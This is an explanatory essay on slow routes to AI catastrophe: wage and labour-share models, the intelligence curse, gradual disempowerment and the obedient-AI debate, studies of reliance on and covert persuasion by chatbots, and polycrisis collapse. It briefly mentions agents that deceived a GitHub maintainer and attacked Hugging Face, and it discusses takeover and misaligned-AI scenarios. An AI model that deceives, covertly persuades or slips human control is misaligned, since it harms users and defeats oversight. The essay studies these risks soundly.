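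The second row could also be worse for workers than it looks. Most goods would be cheap in such a rich economy, but nobody can make ten times as much land. If AI companies seeking land for solar panels drove up the price of farmland fivefold, workers might find it harder to afford food even with two-thirds more money.

### Would wages survive?

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or food. Other work, which might include the arts and hospitality, is *supplementary*. In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and people may keep some of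 the supplementary work for themselves.

Nobody's wage can then exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If AI can translate documents for $5 an hour, a human translator can't charge more for the same work. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power still costs something, but they stop rising with the economy. This puts a ceiling on labour's share:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

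Here Q is the total computing power of the machines, and H is the computing power they would need to do everything human workers can do. If Q equals H, workers get at most half of all income. If Q is 99 times H, workers get at most 1%. As Q grows, their share approaches zero.

In this model, workers' total pay does not fall below its old level. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to, so they could earn their old wages. If workers elsewhere earned less than that, moving some of them into the zone would increase total output. But a competitive economy already employs everyone where they add most to output, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high.

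This result concerns workers as a group, and some of them could still lose badly. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, wages adjust smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and automation is limited only by algorithms, a whole occupation's pay can drop as soon as the right algorithm is developed.

Restrepo therefore predicts relative disempowerment without a fall in total wages. The weak point in his argument is the zone without AI, which would need land and energy that AI companies also want. He accepts that the argument fails if these resources are scarce, but expects AI to help increase their supply. He also shows that combined wages and land rents would still rise. A farmer who owns the farm would benefit from this, but a farmworker who rents a house could face both lower pay and higher rent.

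Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders who rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction, is more worried about wages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports his estimate of a 33% chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, and 67% within a century. Drago and Laine summarise his reasons. AI could increase the number of workers faster than the equipment they need, so that each extra worker adds less. Landowners could take a growing share of income, as they did before industrialisation. AI can also work for less than a human needs to survive.

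Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about how scarce land, energy and equipment would be. Nobody can measure that for an economy that doesn't exist, so Barnett's percentages are rough guesses.

In the nearer future, automation could raise average pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) calculates the labour share at which wages are highest, which depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that the current share is above this level, so further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share. Wages in some industries could still fall, and inequality would grow because few people own most of the capital. A falling labour share is therefore a sign that workers' influence is weakening, but it doesn't show that they are getting poorer.

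#### Jobs that only people can do

AI may always need people to check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers Restrepo by arguing that as automation becomes cheap, human checking becomes the scarce resource. People would also decide what AI should do and take legal responsibility for the results, so they "will indeed be missed".

If this is right, people would keep much of their implicit control, because important work would stop without them. But this holds only if AI can't do the checking, and in Restrepo's model it eventually can. Companies would also have to resist competitive pressure to skip the checks.

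Other jobs might survive because customers prefer a person. Most parents, for example, would probably want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine reply that someone still has to pay the teachers, and that a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools. But parents who still had money or votes could give it a reason, so their argument holds only if people have already lost their other sources of influence.

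### Living on ownership or taxes instead

People without wages could live on dividends if they owned enough of the AI economy. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that most people don't own enough and that the wealth gap would widen. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42% owned no shares. Poorer Americans who do have wealth often have much of it in a house, and a cheap house is little use for producing robots.

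In the past, accumulating capital partly corrected the inequality it caused. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as capital grew, returns to its owners fell and wages rose. Robots that can use the extra hammers would end this correction. The wealthy also have better access to private companies, which grew from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would no longer be able to catch up in the usual way, by bringing in equipment for workers who lack it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

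The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument mixes several questions that need separate answers, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax on capital. If chips last only a few years, for example, their owners have to spend much of their income replacing them.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that humanity as a whole would lose control, which goes beyond extreme inequality. If a thousand families owned everything, some humans would still be in charge. Those families would have to lose control too, perhaps because they relied on AI managers they couldn't understand, or on a state that stopped protecting their property.

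Taxes could easily replace the lost wages. In the last row of the table, total wages fall from 60 to 50, while everyone else receives 950. A 10% tax on the 950 would raise 95, giving workers 145 in total, more than twice what they had before AI. Restrepo suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

The harder problem is making sure the payments continue. People who live on them can't threaten to stop working, so they have to rely on votes or the government's goodwill. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes its AI companies heavily could fall behind one that doesn't. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI use before they lose their reasons to care about citizens.

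### States that don't depend on their citizens' taxes

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals instead of from their citizens' work. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the *resource curse*. Drago and Laine think one reason is that better schools don't increase oil production. They predict an *intelligence curse*, in which powerful companies and states that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people.

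The evidence from resource-rich countries is mixed. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion in a public fund, more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocrat in power for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both received a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty.

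*Token Taxes* uses Oman as an example of a country where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is also weak. The country has $24 trillion in untapped minerals and very widespread poverty, but untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and the country has a long history of war.

Eibl and Hertog think rulers look after people when they believe it will keep them in power. In Oman, the threat of revolt gave the government a reason to spend. Norway had a stable democracy, an honest civil service and a critical press before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

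This suggests that revenue from AI would not by itself make a government abandon its people. Much would depend on the country's institutions when the money arrived, and strong democracies would have the best chance of avoiding this. Another reason for doubt is that many rich democracies make large payments to retired people, partly because retired people vote, even though most of them will never work again.

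But pensioners live in countries that still need everyone else, and even oil states need soldiers, police and clerks. AI could replace all of them. It could also help a government detect a revolt early and put it down with drones, removing the pressure that helped people in Oman. And unlike AI, oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. The history of oil states therefore can't show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens for anything, only what can happen when it doesn't need their taxes.

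### Has it started?

Workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. (The figure near 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from a different measure, so the gap between them isn't a recent fall.)

Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income happened before AI could do much office work. The share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The news site GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions, factories moving abroad and, more recently, automation, and lists AI only as a potential cause. The research company Haver Analytics, using a measure that excludes certain taxes, found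 a fall from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. It looked for a further, AI-driven decline in data up to early 2026 and concluded that "it hasn't happened yet".

The share then fell in each of the next two quarters. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), which uses the official data, fell from 95.5 to 93.7, or about one percentage point of the share in six months. That is fast, but two quarters can't establish a trend, and the figures are revised. The government first put the second quarter at 52.9%, and its later data imply about 53.4%. Total hours worked also grew by 0.4% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, though output grew much faster, at 2.7%.

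Drago and Laine propose tracking where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides roughly 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the intelligence curse was taking hold.

It is harder to tell whether people have begun to lose control of decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Someone who follows an AI's advice about a tax form may be making a sensible choice, so figures on how often people use AI or follow its advice are not enough to show whether they are losing control.

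The study predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Suppose an editor uses AI to produce ten times as many articles, but the articles express the AI's opinions more than the editor's. If such teams outcompete editors who work alone, published opinion could drift from what people think, even though every article still has a human name on it. Labour statistics wouldn't show this, because the editor still has a job.

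### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues first want better measurements of how much influence people are losing in the economy, culture and the state. They also propose limiting AI's influence directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax the revenue AI generates to support people and subsidise human work.

Other proposals would strengthen people's influence. Democratic processes could become faster and more representative, and people could have AI delegates that argue for their interests. Another proposal is research on how to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, working for people.

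Drago and Laine put more weight on which technology gets built. They would protect the world against AI disasters, partly to remove a common argument for putting a few people in control of AI. They favour tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and would eventually give everyone an AI that serves them personally. But in their story about the chief executive, keeping people involved eventually made the company's results worse, so competition would work against this plan.

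Countries compete too, so Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination as well as regulation. But they say "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they think getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough.

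## Whether obedient AI would prevent gradual disempowerment

Critics mainly dispute the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people could gradually lose control even if every AI did what its user wanted. They argue that people could ask such an AI whether they were losing control and what to do about it. A lasting loss of control would then seem to require either misaligned AI or a group of people who seize power for themselves. Researchers already treat both as separate dangers.

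### The objection

In the online discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack, doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers could make each AI follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost.

Greenblatt expects people to ask AI what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. Suppose a company's directors are considering a plan to let their AI choose its own successors. An obedient AI warns them that under this plan, nobody on the board will be able to overrule the AI within ten years, so they reject it. Greenblatt thinks self-interest is enough to motivate this, because shareholders, directors and governments will want to know whether a change would take away their power.

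People could also have AI representatives that invest and negotiate for them. Someone with a thousandth of the world's wealth could have an AI that invests it as well as anyone else's AI, and might still have about the same share decades later. Christiano calls the underlying idea *strategy-stealing*, meaning that people can copy whatever strategy a rival AI uses to gain influence.

People could copy a misaligned AI's strategy half-heartedly and still keep most of their influence. Suppose the AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the long-term future, while people have the other 99% and devote only a tenth of that. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%, a large but one-time gain, and people keep the rest.

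Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, agreed that society serves people partly because it needs their work. But he thought that losing this protection was more likely to concentrate power in a few people, or in plainly misaligned AI, than to disempower everyone. He asked why, if the economy were building gold statues to AI gods while people starved, a politician couldn't win by promising to stop it. He wanted to see a story, plausible at every step, that ended with AI in charge rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

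Some forecasts don't separate these outcomes. One commenter in the same discussion gave about a 40% chance to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover. The 40% combines the outcome Roger doubts with one he expects, so it is little help in judging whether he is right.

### Could people afford to stay in charge?

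One reply is that companies that think over their AI's advice will lose to companies that let the AI decide. Another participant argued that if AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, spending hours or weeks on a real one would be "organizational suicide".

Greenblatt answered that people wouldn't have to make the decisions themselves. If an AI is loyal to its owner and more capable than them, the owner does better by letting it run everything. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive dividends.

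Greenblatt's objection is a good answer if loyal AI costs about the same as any other AI. If it costs more, the effect depends on whether owners pay the extra cost once or every year. A company that falls 10% behind its rivals once and then keeps pace is still 90% of their size a century later, but one that falls another 2% behind every year ends up at about 13%. The objection assumes that the extra cost is small, which nobody can yet check for AI much more capable than people.

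### Who would the AI obey?

Companies and states, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Kulveit argues that these organisations serve people less well than they seem to, and that even a chief executive or prime minister often serves the organisation more than they direct it. AI loyal to the organisation could make this worse. He imagines someone who asks an AI for help and learns that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't legally advise on how to destabilise the government, and offers mental health tips instead.

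David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, gives a longer example. A government starts using an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to favour world peace and others want them to favour the country's own interests, so the instructions end up a muddled mixture. The AI never manages to arrange international cooperation. Factions keep competing to edit the instructions, until the AI mainly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

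Greenblatt accepted that infighting could cause an existential catastrophe if it gave an AI aims seriously at odds with humanity's. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "obedient" means. Greenblatt's objection is strongest for AI that obeys particular people, and Kulveit doubts that anyone is seriously trying to build such AI.

People can also keep their titles after losing their power. British governments still act in the king's name, though the king decides very little. But British monarchs noticed that they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, which gave their successors good reason to give way peacefully. The British example is therefore weak evidence that rulers would lose real power without a fight.

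### Would people ask for the right things?

Even an AI that obeys one person can follow only the wishes that person has. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, was torn on whether obedient AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. When he is pessimistic, he suspects a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them any wiser.

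People often want things that conflict. A voter may want cheaper services this year but also want to still have control over AI in twenty years. The voter's choice might depend on whether an AI draws attention to the savings or to the loss of control. If the voter dislikes worrying about the distant future, an obedient AI might not mention the loss of control. The voter could then end up powerless even though the AI had followed instructions throughout.

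Developers could build AI that gives more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes thinks this might work, but the AI would then deliberately change its users' minds, so they would have less control over it. The developers would also have to be wise enough to want such an AI, and their customers would have to choose it over one that agreed with them.

### A problem no single user can solve

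Suppose ten countries use AI to run their governments, and each requires a person to approve the most important decisions. A country that drops this rule gains $20 billion a year because it can act faster. But each time a country drops it, world affairs become harder for people to follow and correct. This does $5 billion of harm a year to each of the ten countries, including the one that dropped the rule.

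| Countries that drop the rule | Yearly result for a country that keeps it | Yearly result for a country that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| One | −$5 billion | +$15 billion |
| Five | −$25 billion | −$5 billion |
| All ten | – | −$30 billion |

Each government asks its AI what to do, and all ten get the same honest answer. A country gains $15 billion by dropping the rule, whatever the others do, but if all ten drop it, each will be $30 billion worse off than at the start. The AI systems therefore recommend a treaty.

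Five governments sign the treaty, but the other five drop the rule because they think the treaty is a trick or expect to win the race. Each country that signed now loses $25 billion a year and could reduce the loss to $10 billion by leaving. If all five leave, all ten countries end up in the bottom row, even though every AI gave good advice.

A penalty of more than $15 billion a year would remove the temptation to drop the rule. AI could help draft the treaty and catch cheats, but the countries would still have to agree on the penalty and let outsiders inspect their AI, which might reveal military secrets. An AI that obeys one government can't make the other nine accept these terms.

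Duvenaud thinks the main question is whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Better diplomats might find a deal that people had missed, or they might make such clever threats and commitments that no deal is possible. He accepts that obedient AI might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Greenblatt also expects some destructive races. He thinks they could destroy most of the biosphere and leave power extremely unequal, but that humans would survive and keep control through their AI representatives. In the example, a government with obedient AI could still order it to restore the rule. The loss would become permanent only if something else went wrong, for instance if successive generations of AI became less obedient and nobody checked.

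The critics therefore seem right that if loyal AI is cheap, it is hard to explain how *everyone* would lose power, including the people who own the most AI. This is less reassuring for everyone else, because a loyal AI can do much more for a billionaire than for someone with no job, savings or effective vote. The objection also applies only if developers have learned to make AI reliably obedient. One of the paper's authors is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it might make a takeover more likely, as races between developers could.

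### Would it be an existential catastrophe?

The two sides also disagree about which outcomes are bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Some people think such a catastrophe means losing the good things the future could contain, whoever would have brought them about. Others think it matters in itself that people decide their own future.

In the first scenario, people live like well-loved house cats. AI gives them homes, medicine and entertainment, and uses the rest of the world's resources for things they would value if they understood them, but nobody can change what the AI does. This could be a catastrophe if self-government matters greatly, but not if only the good outcomes matter, in which case AI might even manage the future better than people would.

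If the AI kept people just as comfortable but used all other resources to make paperclips, their daily lives would be the same, but humanity would lose nearly everything else it could have achieved. People who hold either view could call this a catastrophe. People's comfort is therefore a poor test of whether a catastrophe has happened, because it doesn't show what happens to the rest of the future.

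In a second outcome, a thousand families own everything and their AI obeys them. Humans are still in control, but only a small minority of them. The essay *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI which reliably obeys its operators could produce states that are unaccountable to their citizens and more stable and totalitarian than any before. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent dystopia, so such a state would count if it were terrible and nobody could ever change it. If the families shared their wealth and left other people free, the arrangement would still be unjust, but it would be much harder to call an existential catastrophe.

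Duvenaud's analogy describes a third outcome. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some have human representatives who honestly argue for their interests, and some own shares. But the representatives can't make money as fast as humans who work only for themselves. Companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it, until even the monkeys with shares have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. If this happened to people everywhere and they could never recover, it would be a catastrophe on either view.

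Carlsmith put the chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, but he was considering AI that had gained power in ways nobody intended. His figure therefore applies better to the paperclip and evicted-monkey scenarios than to the house-cat or thousand-families scenarios.

### Do people hand over their judgement today?

Research on current AI can test one part of the argument, whether people let AI decide what they believe, value and do. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

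A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest for three dangers:

- The AI might give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government was spying on them.
- The user might let the AI make moral judgements, such as whether a partner was a bad person.
- The user might let the AI take over personal decisions or actions, such as what to write to an ex.

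Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But at 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

Most of these figures measure the potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, often by sending messages the AI had drafted. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the AI.

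The ratings are approximate. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. The researchers also looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether someone relied on AI more each month.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common over time, but so did signs that users were in distress. People may have become more willing to confide in AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings, so the increase in cases is weak evidence that AI was making users' judgement worse.

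The users' ratings are more relevant to Byrnes's worry. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief also rated their conversations highly, though those who had acted against their own values did not. A company that trained AI only to please its users could therefore make it worse for their judgement. But the researchers tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and its scores neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such responses.

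#### Secret persuasion

AI could also deliberately change what people want. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. Some then got a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept an ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

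Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion very little, by 0.034 standard deviations. One open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret persuader had seen it mention basic income. The researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the site, and by the end 60% had. Even after allowing for the people it never reached, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain the whole difference. The secret persuader also said less about basic income, typically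 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 for the open one.

Participants whose chatbot was secretly trying to persuade them were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that made its chatbot push harder might persuade more people but lose more customers. It could also train a model specifically to persuade, which the researchers didn't try.

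This is good evidence against the fear that a few hidden instructions could quickly change a country's politics. It is much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, in which AI might also write the news, teach children and advise politicians. The experiment compared people who had the secret persuader with people who didn't, but both groups lived in the same society. If AI slowly changed what everyone thought, both groups would change together, and the comparison would not detect it.

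Neither study measured whether companies and governments still need people. Someone who lets Claude write all their text messages can still have a job that gives them bargaining power, and someone who never uses AI can lose such a job to it. To learn about whole societies, researchers would have to follow organisations for years, recording which decisions people hand to AI and whether they can still take them back.

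## Many smaller harms that add up to collapse

In gradual disempowerment, companies and governments may work better than ever while people lose influence over them. In another slow route, the institutions themselves break down. AI does many kinds of limited damage over the years, and society survives each one but ends up too weak to recover from a shock it could once have absorbed.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *accumulative hypothesis*. She contrasts it with the *decisive hypothesis*, in which a superintelligent AI, such as the paperclip maker, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects in a single abrupt event. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

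| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disruption | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| How it spreads | Almost everywhere at once, because the AI can reach every important system | Along particular links, such as from banks to the companies that borrow from them |
| How the catastrophe develops | It speeds up in one direction, with nothing to hold it back | Problems build up and make each other worse, with some recoveries, until a trigger causes collapse |

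Decisive and accumulative catastrophes could both end suddenly. But a decisive catastrophe would destroy even a healthy society, whereas the event that triggers an accumulative one would cause collapse only if earlier harms had already weakened society.

### The "perfect storm"

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story runs roughly like this:

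1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda become so common that people can't tell what is true, even in messages that seem to come from friends.
2. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, so people stop saying what they think.
3. Criminals break into household devices, such as fridges and mirrors, and join them into botnets that can attack power grids.
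4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people in the dark.
5. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
6. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make worse mistakes as conditions change around them.
7. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

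The story shows well how one problem can make the next harder to handle. But an attack that blacks out three continents would be a disaster for any society, so it is a poor example of a modest trigger. The story also doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

### Bales's three claims

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. As *Understanding polycrisis* explains, a *polycrisis* is a set of simultaneous crises that are entangled, which can multiply the harm.

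The first claim, HARMS, is that AI will do several distinct kinds of damage. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and concentrated wealth. They don't all have to happen. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which didn't use AI, to show how costly even one incident can be. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

This route has the most support of the three. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. But a loss of just over $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, could count as a catastrophe. The experts may also be more worried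 than most, since many volunteered and each rated only the risks they specialised in.

The second claim, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Bales's main reason is that some of them would weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest, which weakens governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Wealthy people with private doctors and gated communities might see little need to act. Disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problem is.

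Suppose, as a simplified example, that a country can repair 100 units of damage a month. Repair crews need working roads and phones, so each unit of damage left over from earlier months lowers the current month's repair capacity by half a unit. AI-assisted cyberattacks do 45 units of damage a month and AI accidents do another 45. The country repairs all 90, so nothing seems wrong. Then a storm does 50 units of damage at once.

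| Continuing harms | Unrepaired damage just after the storm | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks only | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents only | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 65 | 88 | 248 |

The country recovers from the storm within two months if it faces only one of the harms, but if it faces both, the unrepaired damage grows until repairs stop. The only warning before the storm is that the country's spare repair capacity has fallen from 55 units a month to 10.

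The example leaves out some things that would slow a real collapse. People could ration electricity or get help from abroad. Many of the harms also depend on working computers, so a blackout that shut down the data centres would stop most of the disinformation and cyberattacks.

The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm could be existential. Bales describes three main ways this could happen, none of them a simple collapse. A few people, companies or states could gain nearly all the power and keep it. AI could come to make most important decisions, often in pursuit of narrow or badly measured goals, with people unable to regain control. Or AI could take over a society too divided to resist.

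The last of these needs a less capable AI than a takeover of a healthy society would. If a few people hold most of the power and let AI exercise it for them, the AI starts with much of the power it needs. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish found it easier to conquer parts of South America than North America because power in the south was more concentrated, so they could seize a lot of it with a single strike.

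In Bales's model, accumulated harms mostly make other routes to catastrophe more likely. That claim is easier to defend than the claim that they would cause a permanent collapse.

### Bales's assumptions in late 2026

Bales argues that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, but not that it is likely. NASA similarly investigates how a mission might fail. The argument starts from three assumptions about the coming decades, though the polycrisis itself might later make them false.

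*Power stays spread among many people and institutions.* This still looks right, since nobody can yet defy everyone else. The United States and China both have leading AI developers, and Jedlička expects their institutions and the European Union's to keep AI developing at different speeds.

*Change stays slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools.* This assumption looks the least likely to hold, given Amodei's and Christiano's warnings about the speed of AI progress.

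*No AI agent is insatiable or uses wildly unexpected methods to reach a harmless-looking goal.* The claim about insatiability has held up better than the claim about methods. The agents that deceived a GitHub maintainer or attacked Hugging Face used surprising methods, but it seems they were working to finish particular tasks, not to gain unlimited resources.

If the assumptions fail, the traditional takeover becomes more likely, so their failure wouldn't be reassuring. Bales adds that even if they hold only briefly, how people handle that period could matter a great deal.

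### How it differs from gradual disempowerment

Researchers often group this route with the other slow one, in which people lose influence over a society that may be thriving. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, lists mass unemployment, damage to public knowledge and human enfeeblement under accumulative risks. But this route differs because society loses its ability to recover.

People can become disempowered by AI without their society collapsing, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose AI runs a country well. Robots repair storm damage overnight and everyone has a comfortable income, but no vote or strike can change what the government does. That country is in no danger of collapse. In another country, people still have jobs, fair elections and influence over their government, but constant cyberattacks and fake emergency warnings have worn down public services so much that the country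 could collapse.

The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Robot repair crews would make the second country much safer, but they would also give its government one less reason to listen to human engineers.

Some cases fit both routes because the same change reduces both people's influence and a country's ability to recover. Suppose electricity companies let AI run the grid because it is cheaper, and gradually dismiss the engineers who could run it by hand. The engineers lose their bargaining power, and regulators no longer have anyone who can explain the AI's decisions to them. Years later, a cyberattack disables the AI and nobody knows how to restart the grid.

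### Would the survivors rebuild?

Humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations, but Kasirzadeh argues that a collapse in one place could now spread quickly everywhere, because the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation. She points to Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

This explains well how a collapse could become global, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Covid spread almost everywhere, and most economies recovered. Help, such as vaccines and spare parts, also travels through global connections. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery would require only enough capacity for a viable human future, not the return of today's institutions or technologies. A collapse would therefore be existential only if it destroyed that capacity.

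A permanent collapse would therefore probably require something worse than blackouts and riots, such as nuclear or biological war. Accumulated harms could make such a war more likely and leave fewer people able to limit the damage. They could plausibly contribute to an existential catastrophe in this way, but the weapons would cause much of the destruction.

#### People who fight back

Jedlička objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, when societies also have feedback that corrects problems. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects opposition to grow if AI takes more jobs, especially because many of the workers it threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising.

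Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and she leaves open when corrective feedback could no longer contain a crisis. But she expects that if citizens resist surveillance, governments will respond with more of it, and she says little about when resistance would succeed.

Resistance could reduce the damage or add to it. A strike that wins retraining for dismissed workers might prevent unrest later, while a riot during a blackout could delay repairs. Jedlička accepts that conflict might end in violence, and that past success in escaping technological traps doesn't guarantee future success. The objection is therefore a reason to think a smooth slide into collapse is less likely, but it doesn't rule out a violent one.

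#### AI that strengthens defences

AI can also help people defend themselves. It can find software flaws before criminals do, detect phishing emails and make governments more efficient. In the storm example, if AI raised the country's repair capacity from 100 units a month to 130, the country would recover within three months even if both harms continued.

Bales sets aside the possibility that AI's benefits would prevent the harms in order to study the cases where AI does more harm than good. That is reasonable for finding out what could go wrong, but it means the model can't show how likely a polycrisis is. Bales acknowledges that a full assessment would have to consider this possibility.

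AI may help society cope with some harms more than others. Better cybersecurity does nothing for someone who has lost their job to AI. A large bank may also get the best defences years before a small hospital, and attackers can target the hospital. But if AI made society much better at repairing damage of every kind, the argument that smaller harms could add up to collapse would be far weaker.

### Can anyone measure the danger?

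Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too, and that researchers should look for warning signs and simulate how the harms interact. But a realistic model isn't much use if nobody can tell when it is wrong. If every new problem counts as a step towards collapse and every recovery as temporary, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

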